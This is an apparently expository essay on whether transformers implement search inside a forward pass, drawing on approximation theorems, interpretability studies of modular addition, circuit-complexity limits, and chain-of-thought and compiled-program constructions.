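The last two results come from recent preprints, but little here depends on the exact minimum number of layers. Using fewer layers does not remove the need for a large network. Abbasi and Hooshmand describe a single-layer design that needs a large internal vector for continuous targets. For discrete targets, a single internal number is enough, but the feed-forward layers then grow exponentially.

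The proof in *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (Gumaan, 2025) should not be relied on. It constructs another lookup table by dividing the inputs into regions and giving each region its own attention head. The proof assumes that a flat boundary can separate each region from all the others. This fails even for a line cut into three pieces, because no single point separates the middle piece from both ends. The conclusion may still be true, since other researchers reach similar ones by different methods.

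Kratsios and colleagues take an approach that is more relevant to the question of search. They measure how hard a function is by the number of elementary operations, such as additions and maximums, needed to compute it, then convert the computation into a network one operation at a time. For example, the square-root function is as rough as the path of a randomly jittering particle by the usual measure of smoothness, so the classical theory predicts about *ε*⁻² neurons for both. Kratsios and colleagues need only about *ε*⁻¹ for the square root, because it can be computed in few elementary operations.

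One of their examples is finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a road network. With ten points there are 45 possible roads, so a lookup table with a spacing of 0.1 would need 10⁴⁵ cells. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm needs about 1,000 steps. Each step checks whether a route between two points through a third is shorter than the best route so far, and keeps the smaller distance. A network compiled from this algorithm compares alternatives within its forward pass, and it belongs to the same universal family as the lookup tables.

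This is a preprint from June 2026, so its exact rates should be treated with some caution, but the basic idea is much older. Sutherland's notes include the standard result that if a program computes a yes-or-no function of binary inputs in at most *T* steps, some network of size proportional to *T*² computes it too. Universality is therefore compatible with both networks that look things up and networks that compare options.

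### Polynomials can do it too

Universality is also common. Karl Weierstrass proved in the nineteenth century that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. Straight lines joining points on the function's graph can do the same. For *x*², lines joining the points at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 stay within 0.016 of the curve, far closer than the four-unit network above.

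Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are universal approximators too. Sutherland observes that some network, and also some enormous decision tree, could closely approximate a very smart human's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes.

Kratsios and colleagues extend the point to modern networks. Under fairly mild conditions, they find that a family of feedforward networks is universal if and only if it contains some operation that is not affine, meaning not just a weighted sum plus a constant. They conclude that approximation power is a baseline, and that people should compare designs on properties such as stability and how well training works. The commenter who objected to the theorem's appearance in the Rational Animations video was right about this, because a property that transformers share with polynomials and decision trees can't explain what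 is distinctive about how transformers work.

### Existence is not learning

All these theorems prove that suitable weights exist. Finding them through training is a separate problem. Sutherland notes that finding the best weights under squared error is NP-hard even for a single unit of a common type, so computer scientists do not expect any efficient method to succeed in every case. Gradient descent often does well in practice, but the approximation theorems don't explain why.

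They also leave open how much data training needs. A universal family contains networks that fit any labels on a finite set of examples, including random labels. A perfect fit to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on new inputs unless something else narrows the choice of network. Sutherland shows that, for yes-or-no classification, no fixed number of examples is enough to learn a universal family for every source of data.

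In *Transformers Are Universally Consistent*, Ghosh, Bose and Das (2025) try to close part of this gap. They argue that, under certain conditions, the transformer that best fits the data approaches the best possible predictor as the data grow. But they assume that the best-fitting transformer has been found, and ordinary training may not find it. Their bound on the error also shrinks very slowly, like *t*^(−1/(2*d*)), where *d* is the length of the token vectors. They use *t* for both the number of tokens and the number of examples. If *t* is the number of examples, halving the bound takes about a million times as many, even when *d* is only 10.

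Finally, the theorems don't constrain a network's output outside the chosen set of inputs. The four-unit network approximates *x*² between 0 and 1, but for an input of 10 it outputs 0.5625 instead of 100. Another network could match it closely between 0 and 1 and give the right answer at 10. This matters for the three-step argument because memorised answers and a general procedure often differ in practice only on unfamiliar inputs.

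### What practical success suggests

Real networks take thousands or millions of inputs and are far too small to hold the tables in these proofs. Furman infers that the tasks they succeed at must have some structure that arbitrary functions lack, which lets a smaller network represent them. He hypothesizes that this structure is compositional, meaning the function breaks down into simple steps that each use only a few inputs, as a computer program does. On this view, training is a search for a compact program that explains the data.

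Poggio makes a similar argument and gives a formula for the saving. If a smooth function is a composition of parts with *k* inputs each, the number of parameters grows like *ε* to the power −*k*/*s*, where *s* measures the smoothness of the parts. A function of 1,000 inputs might combine them two at a time, using 999 parts. At an error of 0.1 and with *s* = 1, each part needs about 100 parameters, for a total of roughly 100,000 in place of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. (This ignores constant factors and the way errors build up from part to part.)

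The inference that there must be some structure is strong, but the inference that this structure is compositional is weaker, as Furman acknowledges. His main support for it comes from theorems about functions that deep networks can compute efficiently and shallow ones cannot. A person would usually compute these functions step by step, though many are artificial. Other kinds of structure could also help. Photographs, for example, make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, so the inputs to a network that handles photographs may have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels.

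The hypothesis would also be trivially true if it meant only that a forward pass is composed of simple operations, since that holds for anything a computer runs. Furman claims that training finds a further program within these operations, much as an engineer configures a general-purpose chip to act as a particular circuit. He calls this a hypothesis and accepts that researchers have found clear programs in only a few networks.

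Poggio predicts that most weights in a transformer's feed-forward layers can be removed with little loss, which gives one way to test the idea. He mentions evidence that language models can lose up to 99 per cent of their weights in some circumstances, but cites no study for the figure. If this were widely true, it would also weaken Vendrov's argument that networks lack short descriptions because they can be compressed so little. It would not show that the short descriptions are searches, since an algorithm such as Euclid's can be short without searching.

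## Why the same outputs can come from different procedures

The second step of the three-step argument is true, since a forward pass maps inputs to outputs. But a search can do that too. Any procedure that always stops and gives the same output for the same input computes a function. Many searches meet both conditions. A search that uses random numbers also meets them if we count those numbers as part of the input.

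### Noughts and crosses, by search and by table

Two programs play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The first searches by trying every legal move, every reply to that move, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option, and plays the move with the best guaranteed result. If several moves are equally good, it takes the lowest-numbered square.

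The squares of a tic-tac-toe board are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. In one position, X holds 1, 2 and 6, O holds 3, 4 and 5, and it is X's turn.

| X's move | O's possible replies | Guaranteed result for X |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 (draw) or 9 (draw) | Draw |
| 8 | 7 (O wins) or 9 (draw) | Loss |
| 9 | 7 (O wins) or 8 (draw) | Loss |

The program examines 13 later positions: three after X's move, six after O's reply, and four after X fills the last square. It then plays 7. From an empty board, the same procedure examines 549,946 positions, including the empty board. This total counts a position once for each order of moves that leads to it.

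Only 5,478 positions can arise, and in 958 of them the game is already over. The second program therefore needs a table with 4,520 entries, each giving the best move in one position. To play, it looks up the current position and makes the stored move. If a programmer filled in the table by running the first program on every position, the two programs play identically. Only the first program searches during a game. The second never represents an alternative move or what it would lead to, and all the searching behind its moves took place when the programmer made the table.

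A third program could start with an empty table, search whenever it reaches a new position, and store the results. It would search less and less as it played, until it only looked moves up. It would choose the same move in a given position either way, so no one could tell from its moves when it stopped searching.

Timing would distinguish the first two programs, because the search takes far longer on an empty board than near the end of a game. Timing doesn't help with a single forward pass, which goes through the same number of layers for every input. A change of rules would also distinguish the two programs. If three in a row lost instead of won, a programmer could adapt the search program by reversing how it scores finished games, but would have to work out the second program's table again.

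### Universality does not show that networks search

One writer argued in an introductory essay that some neural networks will implement specific search algorithms because neural networks are universal function approximators. A forum commenter replied that a large enough lookup table can also approximate any function, but choosing actions from a table involves no search or planning. The writer agreed, noted that the proof they knew relied on brute force through very large networks, and rewrote the passage without the inference.

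The author was right to withdraw the argument, although its conclusion was true. Universality does not prove that some sets of weights implement search algorithms, but one can prove it by converting such an algorithm into a network step by step, as with the Floyd-Warshall algorithm for shortest routes.

A feedforward network with frozen weights can differ importantly from a lookup table, contrary to the commenter's suggestion. A network compiled from Floyd-Warshall has frozen weights and no recurrence, but it still compares routes. The commenter's guess that recurrence helps with search may still be right, since recurrence lets a network repeat a step without another layer.

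### Block's machine and Marr's levels

Philosophers and cognitive scientists drew this distinction long before transformers existed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers have written out and stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block argued that the machine would not be intelligent even if its replies were as good as a person's, and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

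Nobody could build Block's machine, which stores every answer in advance. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, but a real transformer has to produce answers without storing them all, whether by searching or in some other way.

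David Marr's *Vision* (1982) separates three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what representations and algorithm it uses, and how its hardware carries out the algorithm. One of Marr's examples is a cash register, which may add numbers with the same algorithm as a child who adds columns of digits from right to left, though on very different hardware. In Marr's terms, the approximation theorems are about what a network can compute, while the claim that a transformer searches is about its algorithm.

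### Two methods for the same sum

Small trained networks have learned different algorithms for the same function. One such function is modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

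The weights of a network trained to add modulo 113 show that it places each number on several circles and adds angles. On one circle, the number *n* sits at 14*n*/113 of a full turn. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which wraps around to 37, and the angles for 100 and 50 add up to the angle for 37.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140.2° | −0.768 | 0.640 |
| 50 | 70.1° | 0.341 | 0.940 |
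| 37 | 210.3° | −0.864 | −0.504 |

The network looks up the cosines and sines of the two inputs in its embedding matrix, which stores a vector for each token. It then combines them with the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504

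These are the cosine and sine for 37. The last step gives each possible answer *c* a score equal to the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum, so 37 scores 1.

One circle is not enough, because 45 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer, 37, which scores 1. The two numbers are eight steps apart, and eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to 112/113 of a turn, so they land at nearly the same point on the circle. The network therefore uses four more circles, with 35, 41, 42 and 52 in place of 14. If all five circles count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets only about 1.4.

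The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. A weighted sum of the five cosines also explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores.

The network computes the angle of the sum, which determines the answer, before it scores all 113 possible answers. The scoring only converts that angle into a token, so it is not much of a search.

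Before it relied on this method, the network memorised the training pairs. It got all of those pairs right but did badly on the others, and it became accurate on nearly all pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method had developed gradually before this improvement, which came while training was removing the memorised answers. The same network therefore gave the same answers to the training pairs by two different methods at different times.

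Two fully trained networks can also use different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the Clock and describes a second one, the Pizza, found in networks trained to add with wrap-around at 59. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it then averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average usually lies inside the circle.

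With the numbers from the earlier example, the average of (−0.768, 0.640) and (0.341, 0.940) is (−0.214, 0.790). This point is at 105.1°, and doubling the angle gives 210.3°, the position of 37 (the small mismatch comes from rounding). The network needs only absolute values to approximate this doubling, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is approximately cos 2*t*. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on different inputs.

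The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. When the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the center, whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same average. The Pizza's score for the correct answer therefore shrinks as the inputs move apart. For inputs at angles *A* and *B*, the score for an answer at angle *C* is cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) in the Clock and |cos((*A* − *B*)/2)| cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) in the Pizza. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another.

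Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were all equal. Both were perfectly accurate, but the score for the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs only in the equal-weights network. When they reduced that network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

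The method depended on the network's design. Attention makes it easy to multiply inputs together, and strengthening it caused a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Some networks used methods that Zhong and colleagues did not work out. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that one abstract algorithm underlies the various solutions. This need not contradict the finding that Clock and Pizza differ. Both place numbers on circles and add up cosines, so whether we count them as one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail we include.

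### The same picture from two networks

Networks can also differ in how well organized they are. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small non-transformer networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center, and outputs the pixel's color. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every pixel, and one can draw the activity of any neuron in the same way.

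One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favorites from 15 pictures. For the next round, the site made altered copies of the networks that had drawn the chosen pictures. After many rounds, this produced a picture of a skull. The researchers then gave random weights to a network with the same arrangement of neurons and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

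Inside the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the activity looks like a disorderly patchwork until the output layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network might open the skull's mouth or close one eye, whereas changes to the trained network distort the picture with no recognisable pattern. Because further training works by changing weights, it may affect two networks very differently even if they agree on every input.

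Neither network searches, so the experiment is relevant only to whether networks with the same outputs must work the same way inside. It is also small, and the paper shows only selected examples of changed weights, though the researchers published the full set. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar internal disorder, but the skull experiment is only an analogy for those models.

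### How researchers test claims about procedures

Because different procedures can produce the same outputs, researchers examine the activity between layers. To build a probe, they run the network on many inputs and record the vector *h* at some layer, along with a fact *z* about each input. They then fit a simple formula, such as *w*·*h* + *b*, to predict *z*, and test it on inputs not used for fitting.

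Suppose a transformer plays noughts and crosses, and a probe can predict whether moving to square 8 would lose. This shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to extract, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. A complicated probe may not show even that, because it could compute the answer itself from the position of the pieces. To check for this, researchers can fit the same kind of probe to an untrained network. If the probe does equally well there, its success is little evidence of what the trained network has learned.

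Activation patching tests whether the activity of particular neurons affects the output. Suppose a network is given four symbols and must answer "yes" if both the first pair and the last pair match, or if neither does. The answer is "yes" for AABB and "no" for ACBB. To test a claim that a group of neurons represents whether the first pair matches, researchers can run the network on AABB but replace the activity of those neurons with their activity from a run on ACBB. If the claim is right, the output should change to "no". If the replacement activity comes from a run on DDBB instead, the output should stay "yes", because the first pair still matches even though its letters are different.

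Researchers often repeat such swaps many times and report the share in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

To test for search in noughts and crosses, one could patch in the evaluation of square 8 from a position where moving there wins. A network that compares evaluations should now choose 8, even though the board has not changed. This test can't be run on the table program because it has no evaluations to replace.

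Patching therefore provides stronger evidence than a probe, but it can still mislead because it may put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute about one patching method. Critics objected that a patch may activate a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation misrepresents how the network works. The method's defenders replied that the explanation still lets people predict and control the network. Both points can be right, but the critics' objection is more serious here because a claim that a network searches is about how it normally works.

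### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score on these tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. XOR takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

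The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. The researchers found 85 parts that could each compute XOR alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part. They also started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that might carry them out. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

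Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but not to one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

These networks are far simpler than a language model, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is little behaviour that could distinguish two explanations. Clock and Pizza also explain the same correct answers, but they predict different scores, so Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart. Researchers could decide whether a network searches without identifying its exact algorithm if every explanation that survived testing involved comparing options, or if none did.

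To say that a network carries out an algorithm, one needs a mapping between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the task.

The most important of these assumptions is that no layer loses information about the input, so each input produces different activity. A complicated enough mapping can then recover the input from the activity, compute what the algorithm would do, and translate the result into activity that produces the right output. One could therefore map the noughts and crosses search onto a network that only stores a table, because the mapping itself would do the searching.

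Experiments suggest this is also a practical problem. Sutter and colleagues used language models of up to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested checks which name appears twice and outputs the other one. With a complicated mapping, the accuracy of the swaps reached 100 per cent even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

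### What keeps "it searches" from being trivially true

A claim that a network searches therefore needs restrictions on the mapping that supports it. Most commonly, the mapping must be linear, so that each variable of the algorithm corresponds to certain directions in the network's activity. A linear mapping is much less able to compute the algorithm itself. In the experiment with names, linear mappings did poorly on untrained models and approached perfect accuracy only on the fully trained one, roughly following the model's own performance.

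The mapping should also work on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues found that their complicated mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names they had not used for fitting. For noughts and crosses, one might fit a mapping on some positions and test it on others with different threats.

A mapping should also do much worse on a network with random weights, or on one that can't do the task. It should do better than an equally simple mapping for a rival explanation, such as a table or a set of heuristics. Méloux and colleagues add that an explanation should account for the parts of the network it leaves out, for instance by showing that they have little effect on the behaviour. Otherwise, researchers might find a few neurons that seem to evaluate moves while the rest of the network chooses the move in some other way.

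The test is still not completely objective. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings in the example with names, but admit they can't formally justify the preference. There is also evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, so a test that strictly limits the mapping could miss a real search. Loosening the limit could make a network appear to search when it doesn't.

A simple procedure can look complicated when described in the wrong terms. Researchers who examined networks trained on modular multiplication found a dense mixture of frequencies and concluded that these networks used a less interpretable method than those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had used an analysis suited to addition. With the analysis suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network appears to use logarithms to turn multiplication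 into addition.

Multiplication that wraps around at 7 illustrates the principle. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴ after wrapping around. Adding the exponents to multiply 2 by 4 gives 3⁶, which wraps around to 1. Multiplying directly gives 8, which also wraps around to 1. Describing the numbers as powers of 3 is acceptable because the description comes from the structure of multiplication and is the same for every input, so the network still has to do the calculation.

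## How much search fits in one forward pass

Transformers are universal approximators, but a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't solve some simple problems on long inputs. These claims are compatible because the approximation theorems allow a new, larger network for each input length and margin of error, while complexity theorists ask what a single network can do on inputs of every length.

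A network can search for a setting of yes-or-no variables that makes a logical formula true. A separate group of neurons checks each possible setting, all at the same time, and the network outputs 1 if any group finds a solution. This takes only a few layers however many variables there are, but each extra variable doubles the number of groups. Twenty variables need about a million groups, and 100 need about 10³⁰. The approximation theorems allow a network that large, but nobody could build it.

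### Threshold circuits

Computer scientists study highly parallel computation using circuits, networks of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1, so one gate with *k* = 51 can decide a vote among 101 people. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits of threshold gates whose depth is the same for every input length and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. The network that checks every setting of a formula's variables has a fixed depth, but its size grows exponentially, so it does not show that the problem is in TC⁰.

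A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length. When circuits are compared with real computers, the definition usually also requires that a program with very little memory be able to write out the circuit for any given length. Without this requirement, the class would include some problems that no algorithm can solve.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass of a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that each number inside the network has at most on the order of log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens. For a million tokens, log *n* is about 20, which is enough bits for a number to identify any position in the input but too few for one vector to hold the whole input. Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16, which is a stricter limit once the input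 is long enough. The proof also assumes that the feed-forward networks can be computed with little memory.

The limit comes from the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train. A transformer computes all positions within a layer at the same time, so training can use a lot of parallel hardware. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design would face similar limits.

A single forward pass probably can't solve graph connectivity. Given a set of points with links between some of them, the task is to decide whether a route leads from one given point to another, as in checking whether a maze has a solution. If TC⁰ contained this problem, it would also contain every problem that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n*. Most theorists believe that it doesn't, but nobody has proved this. Merrill and Sabharwal list planning and the satisfiability of logical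 formulas among the other problems beyond a single pass, though the result for satisfiability also assumes that certain complexity classes differ.

The result doesn't rule out a transformer solving any of these problems on short inputs, or being right most of the time on long ones. It also doesn't apply to a model that reads its own earlier output, as every chatbot does.

### Ten rounds for 1,024 steps

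Imagine 1,025 rooms in a row, numbered 0 to 1,024, with a door between each room and the next. If each layer of a network extended the known routes by one room, it would take 1,024 layers to find that room 1,024 is reachable from room 0. Doubling is much faster. Write *R*ₘ(*i*, *j*) for "there is a route from *i* to *j* of at most 2ᵐ steps". Then

*R*ₘ₊₁(*i*, *j*) is true if, for some point *k*, both *R*ₘ(*i*, *k*) and *R*ₘ(*k*, *j*) are true.

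The doors themselves give *R*₀. The first round finds all routes of two steps, the second all routes of four, and the third all routes of eight. For example, the third round joins a route from room 0 to room 4 with a route from room 4 to room 8. After ten rounds, the network has covered every route of up to 1,024 steps. If a single layer could carry out a round, ten layers would be enough.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, designed a transformer that works this way. Its input is a table of *n*² zeros and ones showing which of *n* points have links, followed by *n*³ blank tokens that serve as working space. Each blank token stands for one combination of a start *i*, a midpoint *k* and an end *j*. In one layer, it looks up whether both halves of the route exist. In the next, the position for the pair (*i*, *j*) averages the results over all midpoints, and an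 average above zero means that at least one midpoint worked. Each doubling therefore takes two layers. Another 18 layers work out which position stands for which combination and read off the answer, so the total is

18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A graph of 1,024 points needs 38 layers.

This fits the definition of candidate search reasonably well. The midpoints are the candidates, the network tests each one, and the answer depends on the results. The same weights work for any graph and any pair of endpoints. However, the network outputs only "yes" or "no" and does not rank the routes.

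By this formula, 32 layers can handle 128 points, and 80 layers can handle about 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that an 80-layer model has practically no limit. That is right about depth, but the blank tokens used as working space impose a much lower limit. A graph of 128 points needs about 2.1 million of them, and one of 2.1 billion points would need about 10²⁸. A model with a context window of a million tokens could fit only about 100 points, and 32 layers are more than enough for that. A different design might need fewer tokens. This one also uses some attention heads that can attend to later tokens, and ordinary language models have no such heads.

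Chess shows the same trade-off. A player who considers 30 moves at each turn, four turns ahead, faces 30⁴ = 810,000 final positions. A conventional program can visit them one at a time, which takes little memory but very many steps. A forward pass has few steps, so it would have to evaluate most of the positions in parallel and store them all at once. It could instead examine only the promising moves, but it would need a good way to recognise them.

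A long run of A* fits poorly in a single forward pass because each step depends on the results of the one before. A wide search with a few rounds fits well, so we should look for that kind of search.

### Depth that grows with the input

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer can reuse the same two layers for every doubling, a design called a looped or universal transformer. When the number of repeats grows like log *n*, one set of weights solves connectivity for graphs of every size. No transformer of fixed depth can do this if the usual conjectures hold.

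A looped transformer of this kind can also recognise every regular language. These are roughly the patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check while reading from left to right. One example is tracking the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles. Two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, so a network doesn't have to apply them one at a time. It can combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, reducing 1,024 shuffles to one in ten rounds.

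To see whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of shuffles of five objects. They recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. In models with 6 to 24 layers, doubling this distance took about 4.8 extra layers, close to the 4 in their best theoretical design. Doubling the network's width helped far less, adding only about seven shuffles. The match with the theoretical design suggests that the networks combined shuffles in rounds, but the researchers inferred this from accuracy and did not examine the algorithm inside the networks.

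Pairing works only when two steps can be merged into one of the same kind. Nobody knows a general shortcut for working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, so its gates generally have to be computed in order. Unless such a shortcut exists, even a transformer whose depth grows like a power of log *n* can't solve this problem. A forward pass can therefore carry out a wide search and some long chains of steps, but probably not every long chain.

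### What repeated passes add

A language model can get past these limits by writing intermediate text (a chain of thought) and reading it back. Theorists compare such models with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape and can carry out any algorithm. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if it can produce as many outputs as it needs. Their proof assumes that the transformer computes with numbers of unlimited precision.

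That assumption is unrealistic, and in 2022 Merrill and Sabharwal concluded that transformers with limited precision are not Turing-complete in practice, but they were considering a single pass. Their later paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), shows that a transformer's power depends closely on how many steps it may write. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits them with the result for polynomially many steps, and the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) covers the case with no limit on steps.

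| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Every regular language, and possibly more |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

Writing log *n* steps adds much less than repeating a layer log *n* times, because a token carries very little information from one pass to the next, whereas a repeated layer receives the full vector at every position. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens and may write ten of them. It could write only 1,024 texts, so a wide enough circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written next.

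Longer chains make a practical difference. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports experiments on four arithmetic problems, three of which require many steps that depend on earlier ones. On those three, transformers could represent the correct function only with a chain of thought.

Imitating a Turing machine is an inefficient way to run a search, because the machine has to move along its tape to reach a stored item. An ordinary program can access any item in memory directly. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that transformers can access memory in a similar way. Whenever the program changes an item in memory, the model writes down the item's address and new value. To read the item later, attention finds the most recent entry with that address, so the model never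 needs to erase anything.

Ignoring constant factors, a million-step program could require around 10¹² tokens by the Turing-machine route, but about 400 million by Li and colleagues' method, or 20 million if the program does no multiplication or division. Their examples include Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes by always extending the shortest one found so far. The most direct version of their construction needs a slightly wider network as the run gets longer, while two other versions change the transformer's design instead.

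### Trying and backtracking

A chain of thought can also hold an explicit trial-and-error search. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, built a transformer for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution when it consists of conditions on three variables each. Every condition requires at least one of three things to be true. For example:

1. not A, or not B, or C
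2. not A, or not B, or not C
3. not A, or B, or C
4. not A, or B, or not C
5. A, or B, or C

A solver can start by guessing that A and B are both true. Condition 1 then requires C to be true and condition 2 requires it to be false, so the guess fails. The solver goes back and makes B false, but conditions 3 and 4 then conflict in the same way. Next, it makes A false, which satisfies the first four conditions, and makes B true, which satisfies the fifth.

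Pan and colleagues' transformer writes its guesses, deductions and backtracking as tokens. In a single pass, it compares the current guesses with every condition at once and works out what follows. What it tries next depends on the earlier failures recorded in the text. This is candidate search, but it takes place over the whole generation loop, with each pass contributing one step.

The transformer has seven layers with five attention heads each. For *p* variables, it writes at most *p*·2ᵖ⁺¹ tokens. That is about 42 million for 20 variables, but Pan and colleagues found that most formulas needed no more than 8*p*·2^(0.08*p*), or about 485. They implemented the design in code, and it solved every random formula they tested. But one set of weights handles only formulas up to a chosen size, so larger formulas need a new network. Part of the reason is that ordinary attention never puts all its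 weight on one item, and the resulting errors grow with the size of the problem.

### Programs written into the weights

Engineers can build a network that runs whatever program is in its input, instead of one fixed algorithm. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) constructs such a network with weights chosen by hand. The network's input contains a list of instructions and some memory. A fixed number of layers carries out one instruction, updates the memory and moves a counter to the next instruction. A loop then feeds the result back into the same layers. One of the paper's example programs is a basic calculator.

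Later projects have made this more practical. *Loom* (2026) describes a compiler that translates a subset of the programming language C into instructions for a transformer with only about 8,000 nonzero weights. The developers ran the same instructions on an ordinary interpreter and got identical results on every program they tested. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes how others have added processors to existing language models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B.

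The most ambitious claims come from the company Percepta, whose *Field Notes* (2026) reports that its researchers have built a computer inside a transformer that runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains that the weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple language that C can be translated into. The network has seven layers and vectors of only 36 numbers. It writes out each step of the program as tokens, at a claimed speed of more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor.

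Attention has to find the right item in this growing record, and Percepta's method needs just two numbers per key to do it. Give item *j* the key (2*j*, −*j*²), and look for item *i* with the query (*i*, 1). The score is

2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)²,

which is highest when *j* = *i*. In a search for item 3, items 2 and 4 each score 8 and item 3 scores 9. Because each key is a point in a plane, a geometric shortcut can find the highest score without checking every key. Tzamos claims that the work for each lookup grows only like the logarithm of the record's length.

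Tzamos gives adding 3 and 5 and solving Sudoku as examples of programs. He claims 100 per cent accuracy on Sudoku benchmarks and says the network solved a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes. These figures are the company's own. But the basic idea is sound, because a network that carries out each instruction correctly will correctly run any program made of them, including one that tries options and backtracks.

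Such a network is a fairly direct counterexample to the three-step argument, because it either works as a calculator or performs a search, depending on the program in its input.

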